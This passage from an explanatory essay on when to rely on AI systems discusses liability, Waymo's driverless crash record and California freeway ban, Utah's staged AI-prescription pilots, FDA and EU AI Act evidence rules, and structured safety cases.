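Doctors are also licensed and legally liable. To get a licence, they must pass examinations and work under supervision, and the threat of losing it gives them a reason to be careful and to refer cases they don't understand. Liability lets injured patients claim compensation, which lowers *H* in the formula where money can repair the damage, as with a tenant's lost deposit, but not where it can't, as with a patient's destroyed liver.

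Companies can be liable for what their models tell people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to compensate him (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, mentioned by Pan and colleagues). Regulators can also write liability into the terms on which they let an AI system operate, as Utah has done for prescriptions. So governments can fix the lack of liability, although fixing it doesn't by itself lower the failure rate.

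### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless taxis are perhaps the best-documented case of people relying on an AI system that nobody can test exhaustively. By the end of June 2026, Waymo reports, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its comparison with average human drivers, adjusted for where the cars drove, implies these totals:

| Crashes over the same distance | Waymo | Average human drivers |
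|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |

The reductions are 82% and 95%. Three crashes is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be a reduction of roughly 85%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also found large reductions. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The difference in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

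This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any model's medical advice. Someone choosing between Waymo and an average driver on a city street in Phoenix has good reason to choose Waymo. The choice is less clear for someone who would otherwise ride with a careful, sober driver, because the average includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones.

The total also doesn't show how results differ by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate figure for deaths, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so only about three deaths would be expected in ordinary traffic over this distance.

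The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered the same construction closure on Highway 101, and that in another incident a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

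Three human drivers might also have followed one another into the closure, but these three cars had the same software, and California's regulator complained that the company's cars had repeatedly entered work zones despite earlier corrections. The crash statistics could not have revealed this problem, because they cover other roads and leave out cars that enter a work zone without hitting anything. The shared system also had an advantage, because it let the company take every car off the freeways at once.

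The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting them by version would leave too few miles for reliable statistics on each. It therefore uses pre-release tests and a safety case, rather than this record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A provider of medical advice would find it hard to build a comparable record. Crashes are easy to notice, American companies have to report them, and police records supply the crash rate for human drivers. When a patient follows bad advice and becomes ill, often nobody connects the two. Even for cars, the institute found that Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for the others. Pan and colleagues make the same complaint about AI failures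 in general, because a list of incidents can't yield a rate without a count of how often people used the system.

### After 100 patients, and after 500

Utah is trying to build up a record for medical decisions in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how doctors' review loosens over time:

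1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review every prescription, and both must approve it before the patient gets it.
2. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

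In this last stage, about nine in ten prescriptions reach the patient without a doctor reading them, unless something goes wrong. To move from one stage to the next, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3%. For 500 patients it is about 0.6%. But in the first stage two doctors could stop a bad prescription, so a clean record there is mostly evidence about the system and the doctors together. The doctors' verdicts say more about the system alone. If they disagree with five prescriptions out of 100, the system still meets the 95% target, and its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. (Many disagreements will be harmless, since two good doctors may choose different creams.)

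The formula for the threshold also shows how high the stakes can be for a record of a given size. A bound of 3% is low enough if a failure does up to about 32 times as much harm as a good prescription does good, and a bound of 0.6% is low enough if it does up to about 165 times as much. Those limits may well be reasonable for acne, which Nolla calls "well understood, low risk", but they would not be for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

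The third stage is weaker at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, and each month one is wrong in a way the patient doesn't notice. A doctor has a 10% chance of reviewing it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months, and the first two stages take at least twelve weeks, which leaves about nine months. The monthly samples over that time have about a 61% chance of including at least one of the nine bad prescriptions.

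Under the agreement, Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its legal responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. The company also may not suggest in its advertising that the state endorses the product; the state grants only an exemption from certain rules.

In an earlier Utah pilot with higher stakes, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Clean records at those points would give bounds of 1.2% and 0.3%. But if the 1,250 patients were spread evenly over the drugs, each drug would have only six or seven, far too few to reveal a problem with a particular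 drug. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the first check as 250 renewals per class of drug, which would be considerably better evidence.

According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The 1% mismatch rate is ten times the 0.1% threshold from the paracetamol example, but the comparison means little until we know how many of the mismatches would hurt a patient and how often the doctors were wrong.

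Doctors disagree about whether this is enough. Fortune (2026) reported that physician groups warned the renewals put patients at risk. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a flawed playbook and urges wariness, even though refilling a stable prescription may look like a modest step. The Utah Department of Commerce replies in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that it vets a detailed safety plan before any pilot and consults practising specialists in the field.

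The case for the renewals rests largely on *D*, what patients lose by going without. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says that patients not taking their medication leads to more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. Only some of those patients stopped because they couldn't get a renewal, so the figure overstates what the system could save. But a lapse in blood pressure medicine can do real damage, while a month's wait for acne cream usually means only another month of acne. Renewals therefore have both a larger *D* and a larger *H*, and neither pilot has yet produced the numbers needed to tell which has the stronger case.

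### What regulators require

Under American and European law, the evidence a company must provide for a medical AI system depends mainly on what the company says the product is for. Neither sets a single maximum failure rate for these systems.

In the United States, the maker of a new medical device that resembles one already on the market usually has to show the FDA that it is as safe and effective as the existing one. A high-risk device with no such predecessor generally needs clinical trials. For software that will change, the FDA can approve a plan that lists the permitted changes and the tests each must pass, so the company doesn't need a new approval every time. The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI, which includes the comparison to a medical student, is a request for comments and isn't yet binding.

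European law already requires clinical evidence for medical software. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for emergency patient triage. Providers will have to test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose, state their accuracy in the instructions, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and monitor the systems in use. Providers propose the thresholds and could defend them with a calculation like $B/(B+H)$.

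These duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Both systems leave a large gap because a company that doesn't offer its general chatbot for diagnosis or treatment may not have to provide any of this evidence, even though people ask the chatbot the same questions they would ask a medical device.

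### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case would make the reasons for relying on a model explicit, whether or not the law requires one. It starts with a claim about a particular system and use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Pan and colleagues describe a version called a reliability case. They argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person.

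Suppose a hospital wants to let adult outpatients ask an assistant about paracetamol. Its main claim might be that fewer than one answer in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose. The argument could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader catches at least 80% of dangerous answers | Pharmacists' review of known failures | A kind of failure the grader always passes |
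| Failures are rare on the test prompts | 3,750 independent answers with none flagged | Many tries of the same few prompts |
| The test prompts resemble patients' questions | Random selection from recent conversations | The start of the cold season |
| People with liver disease reach a pharmacist | Trial conversations with such patients | Patients who don't mention the disease |
| Patients get the version that was tested | A contract that fixes the version | An unannounced update |

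The last column is the most useful because it shows what the hospital should watch for and when the evidence expires. Pan and colleagues write that the evidence in such a case expires when the model, its documents or its tools change.

Much of the argument is not statistical. The 95% confidence from the test applies only to the claim in the second row. If the five claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Testing another 10,000 answers would strengthen only the second claim.

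A safety case can go wrong when the people preparing it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a form-filling exercise.

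A hospital can reduce this risk by publishing the argument and paying someone outside the project to look for flaws in it. Most patients won't read 200 pages of evidence, but they could read the main claim and its conditions. Someone with liver disease would then know to call the pharmacist.
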